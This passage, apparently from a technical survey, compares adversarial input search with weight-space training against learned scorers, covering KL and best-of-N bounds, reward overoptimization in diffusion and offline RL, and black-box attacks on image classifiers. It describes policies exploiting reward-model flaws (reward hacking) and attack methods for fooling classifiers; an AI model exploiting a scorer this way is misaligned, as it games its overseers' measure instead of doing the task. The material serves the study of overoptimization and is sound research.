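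A search over text has to replace one token with another, which is a large jump, and gradients are reliable only for small changes unless the scorer is linear. Sampling a token also interrupts the chain rule, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the sampled token unchanged or swaps it for another. REINFORCE avoids this problem by using the token's probability, which changes smoothly with the weights. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) aims to bring chain-rule gradients to discrete choices because REINFORCE's score-function estimate can be noisy. Engineers usually train language policies on scores alone, even when they have the reward model and could compute its gradient. Weight training therefore often also means training without that gradient, and it is easy to attribute an effect of the missing gradient to weight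 training itself.

Noise in the scores hurts searches that rely on them. If each score in the example had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, REINFORCE would gain about 0.08 from 10,000 samples instead of 0.68. Shamir proved in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) that, for convex problems in general, the number of noisy queries must grow at least with the square of the dimension. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) gives a related limit, under which halving the error takes at least about four times as many queries. This limit also holds when the search learns only which of two points is probably better, the kind of feedback human labelers give.

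A KL penalty changes the example most. Suppose the starting policy already varies each coordinate at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, and training shifts every average by 0.01. Each shift adds half a nat to the KL divergence, for a total of 5,000 nats. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, the exploit gains 1 point but incurs a penalty of 500, and the best compromise gains about 0.001. At the same β, the penalty for a one-in-a-million phrase is only about 1.4 points. The penalty therefore removes nearly all the gain from exploiting a flaw spread thinly over thousands of coordinates, but a single overrated phrase can still raise the score by more than its penalty. An input search could subtract a similar penalty for improbable text, so this protection comes from the prior rather than from the use of weights.

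### Where each method falls

The table applies the five differences to the main methods for finding high scores or failures. Natural evolution strategies estimate a gradient from the scores of random nearby points. An adversarial policy is trained to make a fixed opponent lose.

The feedback column is somewhat simplified, since a search can receive more information than scores alone but less than a gradient. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversarial policies for a soccer video game. Some could observe the opponent's internal activations but received no gradient from it. These policies did as well after 5 million steps of play as ordinary adversarial policies did after 50 million.

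| Method | What it varies | Feedback | One solution must serve | Prior | Objective asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | One picture | Gradient | That picture | Closeness to a real picture | Failure |
| Unlimited ascent on a picture | One picture | Gradient | That picture | None, or hand-made smoothness rules | High score |
| Finite differences, natural evolution strategies | One picture | Scores | That picture | Closeness to a real picture | Failure |
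| Gradient-guided token search | One piece of text | Gradient | One prompt or many | Weak or none | Either |
| Universal perturbation or phrase | One shared change | Usually gradient | Most inputs | Small size or short length | Failure |
| Search over a generator's random numbers | Those numbers | Gradient or scores | One output | The trained generator | Either |
| Classifier guidance | A picture during denoising | Gradient | That picture | The diffusion model | High score |
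| Generator trained through a frozen scorer | Weights | Gradient | All inputs, on average | The starting weights | Either |
| Actor trained through a critic | Weights | Gradient | All situations, on average | Usually none | High score |
| Best-of-N | Nothing (it selects from samples) | Scores | One prompt | The unchanged language model | High score |
| RLHF with PPO | Weights | Scores | All prompts, on average | The starting model, plus a KL penalty | High score |
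| Adversarial game-playing policy | Weights | Game rewards | All game positions, on average | Usually none | Opponent's failure |
| Language model trained to attack another | Weights | Scores | All its prompts, on average | A pretrained language model | Target's failure |

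## Measuring both searches in common units

Comparing the strength of two searches requires a unit for how hard each has searched. Researchers use at least five: bits of selection, KL divergence from a base model, the number of queries to the scorer, computing power, and the size of the change to an input. The choice of unit can change the measured gap between two searches by many orders of magnitude, and can even change which one counts as stronger.

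### Bits of selection

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a search by how rarely chance would do as well. Rank all possible outputs, here by score, and find the share of them that rank at least as high as the output the search returned. Then

bits of selection = −log₂(share at least as good)

An output that scores in the top thousandth has about 10 bits of optimization, and one in the top millionth has about 20. An output's rank depends on which probability distribution over outputs is used as the reference. If a scorer prefers English to gibberish, an ordinary 60-letter sentence has about one bit relative to a language model's usual output, but well over a hundred relative to random strings of letters. For policy training, the natural reference is the output distribution of the base model, the model from which training started.

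One can compute the figure by drawing samples from the base model and counting how many score at least as high. With 8,192 samples, this works up to about 13 bits. Past that point, one has to guess the shape of the distribution's tail. A score 10 standard deviations above the mean has about 77 bits if the scores follow a normal distribution, and possibly far fewer if they don't.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Another distinguished power, which shows in the results, from effort, which depends on the search method. Bits of selection measure only power, so a lucky guess scores the same as a long search that returns the same output. Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their work once while the machine had to search again in every game. A trained policy poses the same problem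 because it is an amortized optimizer.

### KL divergence and best-of-N

KL divergence describes a whole distribution of outputs rather than a single one, but it equals the bits of selection when a search draws from the base model until an output reaches a set threshold. If a share w of base outputs would meet that threshold, every output that meets it becomes 1/w times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log(1/w) (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this kind of selection to explain why KL can measure the amount of optimization.

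Best-of-N takes a little more work. Assume that no two outputs have the same score and that each output is individually very improbable. Replace each output by u, the share of base outputs that score below it. For one random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the best draw has density N·u^(N−1). That density is also the factor by which best-of-N makes an output of that rank more likely than the base model does. KL is the average logarithm of the factor:

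KL = average of [ log N + (N − 1)·log u ] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N draws. With N = 8,192, log N is 9.0 and the KL divergence is 8.0 nats, or 11.6 bits. The winning output has 13.8 bits of selection on average, so the two measures differ by about two bits.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the base model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, and the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large N is. The formula grows without limit because it treats repeated draws of the same output as further selection.

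The error is small when repeated outputs are unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For N = 8,192, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if no reply is likelier than about one in 13 billion. Long replies often meet that condition, but short factual ones don't. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at an N of about 20. Plots that rely on it can overstate the KL divergence of best-of-N.

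Even when two methods sample from the same model, which one does better can depend on whether they are compared at equal numbers of draws or at equal KL divergence from that model. Best-of-8,192 returns an output that, on average, one base output in 8,193 would beat. Drawing until an output passes a threshold, set so that this also takes 8,192 draws on average, gives a better result, which only one base output in 16,384 would beat. But its KL is 9.0 nats, compared with 8.0 for best-of-8,192. If the threshold is lowered to bring the KL down to 8.0, about one in 6,000 would beat the result, so the threshold method does worse than best-of-8,192.

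Best-of-N performs close to the best possible under a KL limit. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that for long outputs, the best-of-N distribution approaches the one with the highest average score under that limit. They assumed that each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and that the score is a sum of local terms. Only the per-token difference vanishes, and N has to grow exponentially with length. With those reservations, best-of-N is a reasonable approximation of an ideal KL-limited policy, though not of the policy PPO actually reaches.

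For a trained policy, engineers estimate KL from samples. The obvious estimate averages log(1/r) over the policy's outputs, where r is the base model's probability for an output divided by the policy's. This estimate is right on average but noisy, since many terms are negative although KL can't be. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) recommends averaging (r − 1) − log r instead, which has the same mean and is never negative. In a test with two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart, this reduced the standard deviation of a single term from 20 times the true KL to 1.4 times.

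Even a precise KL estimate can mislead. If a policy learns to open every reply with an unusual greeting, its KL rises, but its score may not change. A large change on a few prompts can also have little effect on the average KL. A phrase that the base model writes once in a million replies adds 13.8 nats where the policy uses it, but only about 0.14 nats to the average if the policy uses it on 1% of prompts. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for similar gains, and they advised against using KL to compare different optimization algorithms.

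### A ceiling on the gain from a given KL

KL does limit how much a policy can gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proved this for a simple model in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average is μ. Let K be the trained policy's KL divergence from it. The proof starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function f:

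average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log( average of e^f under Q )

Take P as the trained policy, Q as the base policy, and f as t·(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing through by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

For best-of-8,192, K is 8.0 nats and the ceiling is 4.0σ. The best of 8,192 normal draws averages about 3.8σ, so a perfect scorer would nearly reach the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling takes four times the KL, or 32 nats, and best-of-N would need about 200 trillion draws to get there. The proof doesn't depend on how engineers arrived at the policy, so the ceiling also applies to weight-space training.

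The second ceiling comes from the preference data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other response. If a prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, the policy can at best pick the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws. Together the two limits are

gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data term is 6.4 nats and the ceiling is 3.6σ. Best-of-8,192 would already be past the point where more KL can raise the ceiling. The bound also holds with noisy labels, and for large K and M, a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound if the comparisons are well chosen.

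Aouad and his colleagues then tested how gold reward depends on M. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to compute the gold rewards and to label up to 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 replies from a fixed language model and used the proxy to select among them. They recorded the highest average gold reward that any amount of selection achieved.

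For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across model sizes, noise levels and selection methods, the √log M fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. These results are stronger evidence against growth in √M or M than they are for √log M in particular. A line in log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when that proxy's labels were noisy. Each fit used only ten models, and the √log M and log M curves are hard to tell apart over this range of M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted better than log M.

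The selection methods were best-of-N and reweighting, which gives each of the 8,192 replies a probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy score. Reweighting approximates the optimal policy of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, but both methods can only return replies from the pool, all of which the base model wrote. Policy training, which can produce replies outside the pool, remains for future work.

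The theorem also explains less about exploits than its subject suggests. Its ceiling stops rising once K passes the data term, whereas under overoptimization, gold reward falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so its average equals the average gold reward and there is nothing to exploit. The theorem also assumes normally distributed rewards. If the proxy's errors have heavy tails, a KL limit need not guarantee any true gain, as *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows.

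### Inputs that the base model would almost never produce

A search that always returns the same output x has a KL divergence of −log π₀(x), where π₀ is the base model. Suppose an input search appends 20 tokens to a reply, and the base model gives each of them a probability of one in 50,000. The KL is then 216 nats, and best-of-N would need around 10^94 draws to have a fair chance of producing the string. An input search that uses the gradient to choose which tokens to swap might find it in thousands of queries. At 216 nats the ceiling σ√(2K) is about 21σ, so it hardly constrains the search.

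A model of photographs learns how neighboring pixels go together. An adversarial change follows the scorer's weights instead, so it is unlikely to preserve those patterns. Each pixel becomes only slightly improbable, but log-probabilities add up over thousands of pixels. *PixelDefend* (2017) tested this with a generative model of small photographs that had no information about the attacks or the classifier. The model's likelihoods for ordinary test pictures were similar to those for training pictures, but its likelihoods for adversarial pictures were clearly different.

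So a change can be very small in size but very large in KL, and the same mismatch occurs in text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) compares three sentences by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable their tokens are, on average, under a language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" keeps the meaning and raises it to 1,045.

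### Queries, computing power and size

A query is one evaluation of the scorer. Queries are easy to count but hard to compare, because some return a gradient and others only a score. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses a gradient-free attack that scores two opposite points along each random direction. A step that averages n directions therefore takes 2n queries and still gives only a rough estimate of the gradient.

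For training, the comparison also depends on how the queries are divided. A run that scores a million replies makes a million queries. Dividing these by 1,000 prompts gives 1,000 queries per prompt, comparable to a serious input search, while dividing them by ten million later uses gives a tenth of a query per use.

Both kinds of query can be compared by the computation they require. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) recommend this measure for attacks on language models in *Risk Under Pressure*, because attacks with the same number of queries can differ in computation by orders of magnitude. A forward pass is usually estimated to take two operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass that computes the gradient takes another four. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer and 1,000-token texts, writing one reply takes 8 trillion operations and scoring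 it takes 1.2 trillion. Computing a gradient from the scorer takes 3.6 trillion, including the forward pass. An input search could therefore compute about 21,000 gradients with the computation used for best-of-8,192.

This unit's weakness is that it leaves out work done beforehand. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a look-up table of ready-made attacks would count as using zero operations. Likewise, a pretrained policy starts with knowledge that took far more computing power to acquire than the training run being measured.

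Measuring the size of a change requires an original to compare against and a choice of metric. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a color picture by 0.007 is a minute change when measured by the largest single difference, but in straight-line distance it equals switching about seven of those numbers from 0 to 1. A policy that writes its replies from scratch has no original to compare them with. The distance its weights have moved is a poor substitute, because in many networks doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged.

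### Which unit ranks the searches

All the units can be computed for the same scorer in the case of the linear flaw with 10,000 coordinates. Under the base distribution, each coordinate's sign is set by a fair coin flip. Every search may move each coordinate by 0.01, so the searches are all equal in the size of change they allow. By the end of training, the REINFORCE policies have each coordinate's sign fixed.

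| Search | Gain in score | Scorer queries | Bits of selection | KL from fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of a million random patterns | 0.05 | 1,000,000 scores | about 20 | about 18 bits |
| REINFORCE, 100 samples | 0.08 | 100 scores | about 50 | 10,000 bits |
| REINFORCE, 10,000 samples | 0.68 | 10,000 scores | about 3,700 | 10,000 bits |
| One step along the gradient's signs | 1 | 1 gradient | 10,000 | 10,000 bits |

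Measured by queries, best-of-N would be the strongest search, though it gains the least. KL doesn't distinguish the last three searches, though their gains differ by a factor of twelve. REINFORCE with 100 samples sets all 10,000 signs but gets only 54% of them right, so most of its KL doesn't raise the score. Only bits of selection rank the searches by their gains, and they do so by definition, because they are the score's rank on another scale.

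No single unit ranks input search against weight-space training, because result, movement away from the base model, and effort are different quantities. For a training run, it makes sense to report the proxy score as bits of selection under the base model (or as "more than 13 bits" if none of 8,192 samples reaches it), together with KL, both on average and for the most extreme prompts. Describing effort requires the number of queries, whether they returned gradients or scores, and the total computation, with one-time computation listed separately from computation per prompt. The size of the change to the input is worth reporting only where there is an original input.

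None of these figures measure whether a high score is deserved, so the comparison also needs each search's gold reward at the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike at equal proxy score than at equal KL. If input search has a much lower gold reward than the trained policy at the same proxy score, the scorer has exploits that the policy is not relying on at that score. If both have low gold rewards, training has found exploits too, whatever its KL.

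## Training weights with the scorer's gradient

One can isolate the effect of training weights by keeping the scorer's gradient but using it to train a network that alters images, instead of computing the alteration for each image separately. Researchers built such networks in 2017, mainly to make attacks faster.

### Networks that produce adversarial examples

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network G that takes in a picture x and returns an altered picture, to which a fixed classifier f should give a chosen wrong label. Training minimized the average over pictures of

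λ · d( G(x), x ) + d( f(G(x)), y′ )

Here d is a distance, and y′ is the classifier's original output with the chosen label raised above all the others. The constant λ sets how much the altered picture must resemble the original. Training kept the classifier's weights frozen and used the chain rule to pass its gradient back to the weights of G.

The MNIST experiments used three designs of G, with a separate network trained for each target digit. With λ at 0.010, the classifier gave the target label to between 62% and 69% of the altered digits, depending on the design. With λ at 0.001, the range rose to 89% to 96%, but the digits looked less like the originals, so some of that gain may come from real changes to the digit. On ImageNet, training took only 6,400 steps of 20 pictures each. One design learned to add nearly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every picture, which made the classifier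 label some of them "soccer ball" and left its labels for others unchanged.

These exploits mostly failed against other classifiers. One generator succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it was trained on, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. Its success rate was 15.7% against the one that had the same architecture and differed only in its random starting weights.

Baluja and Fischer described per-image optimizers as slower but more powerful than other attacks. They set no hard limit on the size of a change, however, so their success rates can't be compared with those of projected gradient descent inside a ball. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, made that comparison possible. Their method, AdvGAN, trains a generator to output the change G(x), which is then added to x, by minimizing

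L_adv + a · L_GAN + b · L_hinge

with a and b as weights. L_adv is the classifier's loss on the chosen wrong label. L_GAN is low when a discriminator can't tell altered pictures from real ones. L_hinge is zero until the total size of the change exceeds a set amount, and grows from there. On MNIST every attack also had to keep each pixel within 0.3 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator fooled an ordinary classifier on 98.3% of digits with all three terms and on 91.1% without the discriminator.

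The harder target was a published network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%. In Xiao and colleagues' own comparison, projected gradient descent reduced it only to 93.66%, and a slower optimizer that works on each image separately reduced it to 91.69%.

The per-image search lost to the trained network because it stopped short of the most damaging picture inside the ball, which for any given digit is at least as damaging as whatever the generator produces. *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry and colleagues' public leaderboard, suggests how far short. It lists attacks on a companion network that was made with the same published code and whose weights were at first kept secret. One run of 100 gradient steps reduced that network's accuracy to 92.52%. Fifty runs from random starting points, keeping the best result for each digit, reduced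 it to 89.62%. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues' original paper reported that their best MNIST model kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Later per-image attacks had reduced the companion network's accuracy to 88.00% by August 2021.

The two networks are not identical, so a one-point difference between them means little. But restarts alone made a difference of 2.9 points, more than half of AdvGAN's lead over projected gradient descent. AdvGAN most plausibly did about as well as a thorough input search of its day and better than a less thorough one.

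A trained generator altered 1,000 images of digits in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the one-step sign method and over three hours for the per-image optimizer. These times don't include training the generator.

Later results are mixed. *NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024) compared AdvGAN, its own improved generator and several per-image attacks on small color photographs, with the same limit on each pixel's change. Against one classifier, AdvGAN succeeded on 97.1% of pictures and the best per-image attack on 90.5%. Against another, the best per-image attack succeeded on 97.5% and the two generators on 86.9% and 89.4%. When the attacks had to produce a specified wrong label, the improved generator averaged 96.9%, while no per-image attack averaged more than 22.1%.

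That last gap reflects the limits of the per-image attacks more than the strength of the generators. Each success by a generator proves that a suitable picture exists inside the ball, and the iterative per-image attacks searched for only ten steps. A trained network can also do better than a short search from scratch because it draws on what worked for other pictures. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* allows for this exception.

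Xie and colleagues timed AdvGAN at 0.12 seconds for 10,000 pictures, against about 17 seconds for a ten-step attack. Their generators trained for 150 passes over 50,000 pictures, which took 7.5 million gradient evaluations of the classifier. The ten-step attack could handle 750,000 pictures with the same number of evaluations, so training saves evaluations only for someone attacking more pictures than that.

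### Image generators trained on a differentiable reward

Fine-tuning a diffusion model to make pictures people like, with a reward model standing in for the people, is closer to ordinary policy training than training an attack generator, whose objective rewards failures. Two methods from 2023 pass the reward model's gradient into the diffusion model's weights: DRaFT (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*) and AlignProp (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*). Both start from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model.

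The model makes a picture in about 50 denoising steps, using the same weights at each step, and the reward model scores the finished picture. Training propagates the gradient of that score backward from the pixels through the denoising steps, and adds up each weight's contributions from all the steps. Storing everything this calculation needs would take about a terabyte of memory. Both methods therefore recompute intermediate values when they need them, and train a small correction while leaving the original weights W unchanged. A layer then computes Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). In AlignProp, this correction reduces the number of trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000, and the two measures together reduce memory use to about 15 gigabytes.

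Both groups compared their method with reinforcement learning that trained the same kind of model from scores alone. Clark and colleagues maximized the score of an aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10, more than 200 times faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a given score on a model of human preferences in 48 minutes, compared with about 23 hours for reinforcement learning. Both methods in each comparison train weights, so the speed comes from the gradient. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) finds that gradient-based methods often also perform better at the end of training.

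The gains also extended to prompts outside the training set, so what the weights learned about the scorer was not specific to individual prompts. Training with AlignProp on the names of some animals raised the average aesthetic score from 5.73 to 8.94 for those animals and from 5.64 to 8.71 for animals not used in training.

Some of the improvement was real, since people judged AlignProp's pictures better in quality than the original model's in 79% of comparisons. But when Prabhudesai and colleagues used the full gradient through all the denoising steps, the model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. DRaFT's pictures also improved at first, then became nearly identical high-scoring images.

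Other rewards distorted the images in different ways. A DRaFT model rewarded for images that are hard to compress filled them with fine texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Another was rewarded for its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. After many training steps, its score was still rising but its images were getting worse. Models trained on human preference scores tended to produce vivid, heavily detailed images, even when the prompt was for a simple drawing.

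Clark and colleagues also report scores that roughly indicate how much of the gain was specific to one scorer. Two of their reward models, PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), were trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. Training directly on HPSv2 raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. An improvement in quality that both models reward would have carried over more fully, but the other four fifths need not all be exploitation, because the two models may reflect different tastes.

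In one experiment, researchers trained a diffusion model with the objective of an adversarial attack, so that an ImageNet classifier would label pictures made from prompts such as "mouse" as "cat". The animals kept roughly their own shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Training with the classifier's gradient exploited the classifier's excessive reliance on texture, but the pictures were still recognizable animals, unlike the static that unlimited gradient ascent on pixels produces.

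### Whether the reward or the objective is at fault

Clark and colleagues took the collapse as evidence of deficiencies in the reward models, and hoped that faster training would help people find and fix them. They tried dropout, randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units during training, but it did not prevent the collapse. They also added a reward for differences between pictures, which restored some variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylized.

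Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) blame the objective instead in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The average score is highest when every picture is a top-scoring one, as with a generator trained against a frozen discriminator. If a single picture scores highest for a prompt, the model with the highest average score draws that picture every time, however good the reward model is. Dropout doesn't prevent this, because it only replaces the reward function with another that has its own maximum.

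Each group has a point about a different fault. The mathematics correctly explains the loss of variety, but an ugly picture can get the top score only if the reward model overrates it. If the top-scoring picture were a superb astronaut on a unicorn, the model would repeat it endlessly, but the picture would not be an exploit. The argument also predicts one picture per prompt, not one picture for all prompts. A single picture for all prompts is optimal only if the reward does not depend on the prompt, which is true of the aesthetic predictor but not of the human preference score.

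A KL penalty changes the objective so that the ideal model keeps some variety. Jena and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune, because its best weight differed about a hundredfold between two versions of Stable Diffusion and testing each value took 32 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Clark and colleagues got better results by training without a penalty and then shrinking the correction BA by a constant factor, which moves the model part of the way back to its starting point. Jena and colleagues object that both remedies restrain every denoising step equally, although the early steps determine a picture's composition and the later ones its details. Jena and colleagues therefore keep the original model's influence strong in the early steps and shift to the fine-tuned model toward the end.

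### Actors trained through a learned critic

Diffusion models begin with a strong prior toward realistic pictures. Actors in offline reinforcement learning usually begin with random weights. The word "offline" means that the policy learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't try anything out. A critic Q(s, a) learns to estimate the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The actor then trains on the critic's gradient, by the same chain-rule update as a generator trained through a frozen scorer. (Clark and colleagues tried this update on their image generator as well. It did better than the full gradient through all 50 steps, but not as well as their shortened versions.)

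The record contains only some of the possible actions, so the critic has to extrapolate to the rest, and the actor moves toward whichever actions the extrapolation rates highest. An agent that could act would try an overrated action, get a poor result and correct the critic. Offline training has no such correction, and the error compounds because the critic's training target for one situation is the immediate reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next situation, with the actor choosing the next action. If γ is 0.99 and the actor's choices add an overestimate of 1 point at every step, the errors accumulate to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

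Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the problem on simulated robots. One agent learned to control a robot in the ordinary way, and a second used the same algorithm to learn from the first agent's stored experience. The second did much worse, even when both trained at the same time on the same stored experience. When the stored experience came only from an expert, the second agent soon chose actions that the expert never took, because the critic overrated them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed a simulated runner whose real performance improved and then deteriorated during offline training. More data generally did not prevent this deterioration. The pattern is overoptimization in the sense used for language models, with the critic's estimate as the proxy reward and the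 runner's actual return as the gold reward.

One remedy, which Fujimoto and his colleagues adopted, is to limit the actor to actions resembling those in the record. Another changes the critic. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the critic's loss, averaged over the recorded situations:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions

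The slope of the first term for an action is that action's share of the sum, so the penalty pushes down hardest on the actions the critic rates highest. Suppose the critic gives 5 to the only recorded action and 9 to an untried one. The untried action's share is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁵), so it receives 98% of the downward pressure, while the second term pushes the recorded action up. With a large enough weight on the penalty, and under certain assumptions, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is provably no higher than its true value. But the critic will also underrate good actions that are missing from the record.

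### What carries over from inputs to weights

Training weights instead of searching over inputs gives little protection against exploits if the training uses the scorer's gradient. Networks trained to generate attacks did nearly as well as thorough searches on each image, and sometimes better than brief ones. Reward-trained image models and offline actors found exploits even though they were trained only to get high scores.

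However, the scorer's gradient can become much less useful as it is carried back to the weights. Clark and colleagues found that gradients carried back through many denoising steps grew so large that they disrupted training. After the same number of training steps, using all 50 denoising steps gave an average preference score of 0.303, while using only the last one gave 0.347. But Prabhudesai and colleagues got a higher reward by varying the number of denoising steps at random between 0 and 50 than by always using one. Training weights with a gradient can therefore be a weaker search than the scorer's gradient alone would suggest, for reasons that are unrelated to the scorer's quality and that better engineering can remove.

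A gradient search on individual inputs is a reasonable guide to the flaws this kind of training may find, at least those that many inputs share. A policy with a strong prior may exploit the same flaw in a more natural-looking form, as with the cat-textured mice. If a scorer fails such a search, it needs repair, or training needs a penalty or an early stop. The search is a less direct guide for language policies, because their training seldom uses the reward model's gradient.

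## Searching with scores alone

Attacks on image classifiers often have to work from scores alone, as does the training of language policies. A company that sells a classifier over the internet may let customers submit pictures and read the scores but keep the weights private. Attacks under this restriction show how much a search loses without the gradient.

### Rebuilding the gradient

The most direct approach is to measure the slopes one at a time. *ZOO* (2017) describes an attack that raises a single pixel value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the scores:

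slope for pixel value i ≈ [ s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in that value and 0 in all the others. Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, takes 268,203 numbers as input, so one full gradient costs 536,406 queries. Someone with the weights gets it from one forward and one backward pass. To save queries, the attack updates only 128 values at a time and searches over a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which it stretches to the size of the photograph.

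ZOO fooled Inception-v3 88.9% of the time, using about 384,000 queries per photograph. The gradient attack it imitates succeeded every time, with changes about a third as large. On the much smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR10, the two attacks did almost equally well. Both always succeeded when any wrong label would do, and ZOO succeeded at least 96.8% of the time when it had to produce a particular wrong label.

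Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured slopes along random directions instead. Their attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n patterns of noise u, adds each to the whole picture and subtracts it, and averages the patterns according to how much they changed the score:

estimated gradient = (1/2nσ) · Σⱼ [ s(x + σuⱼ) − s(x − σuⱼ) ] · uⱼ

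Here σ sets the strength of the noise. Projected gradient descent then uses the estimate in place of the true gradient. The formula is REINFORCE, the score-function estimator, applied to a simple policy that outputs one image plus noise and whose only weights are the image's pixel values. Attacks on single images and the training of language models therefore use the same estimator as well as the same kind of feedback.

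Ilyas and his colleagues picked a random wrong label for each of 1,000 photographs and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.05. NES made Inception-v3 give the chosen label for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

### When the classifier returns only a label

Some classifiers return only a label, without a score. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding random noise to the picture many times and checking how well the target label survived. The attack still succeeded on 90% of photographs, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, over 200 times as many as with scores.

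The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from a picture that the classifier labels differently from the original photograph, such as random noise. It moves toward the photograph in small random steps, rejecting any step that brings back the correct label. On the classifier ResNet-50, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries. Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong gradient method, needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, while DeepFool, a faster gradient method, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Boundary Attack's final changes were typically smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack and slightly larger than DeepFool's. Searching without a gradient therefore took far more runs of the classifier but did not make the exploits much worse.

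Better methods then needed fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a search that takes a point on the boundary between two labels, checks which side random nearby points fall on, and averages their directions to estimate the gradient's direction. After 5,000 queries on an ImageNet classifier, its median change to the image was smaller than the Boundary Attack's after 20,000.

### Guessing in the right shapes

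*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) drops gradient estimation. The attack first covers the picture with faint vertical stripes of random color. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each color channel inside it up or down by the full permitted amount, and keeps the change if it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

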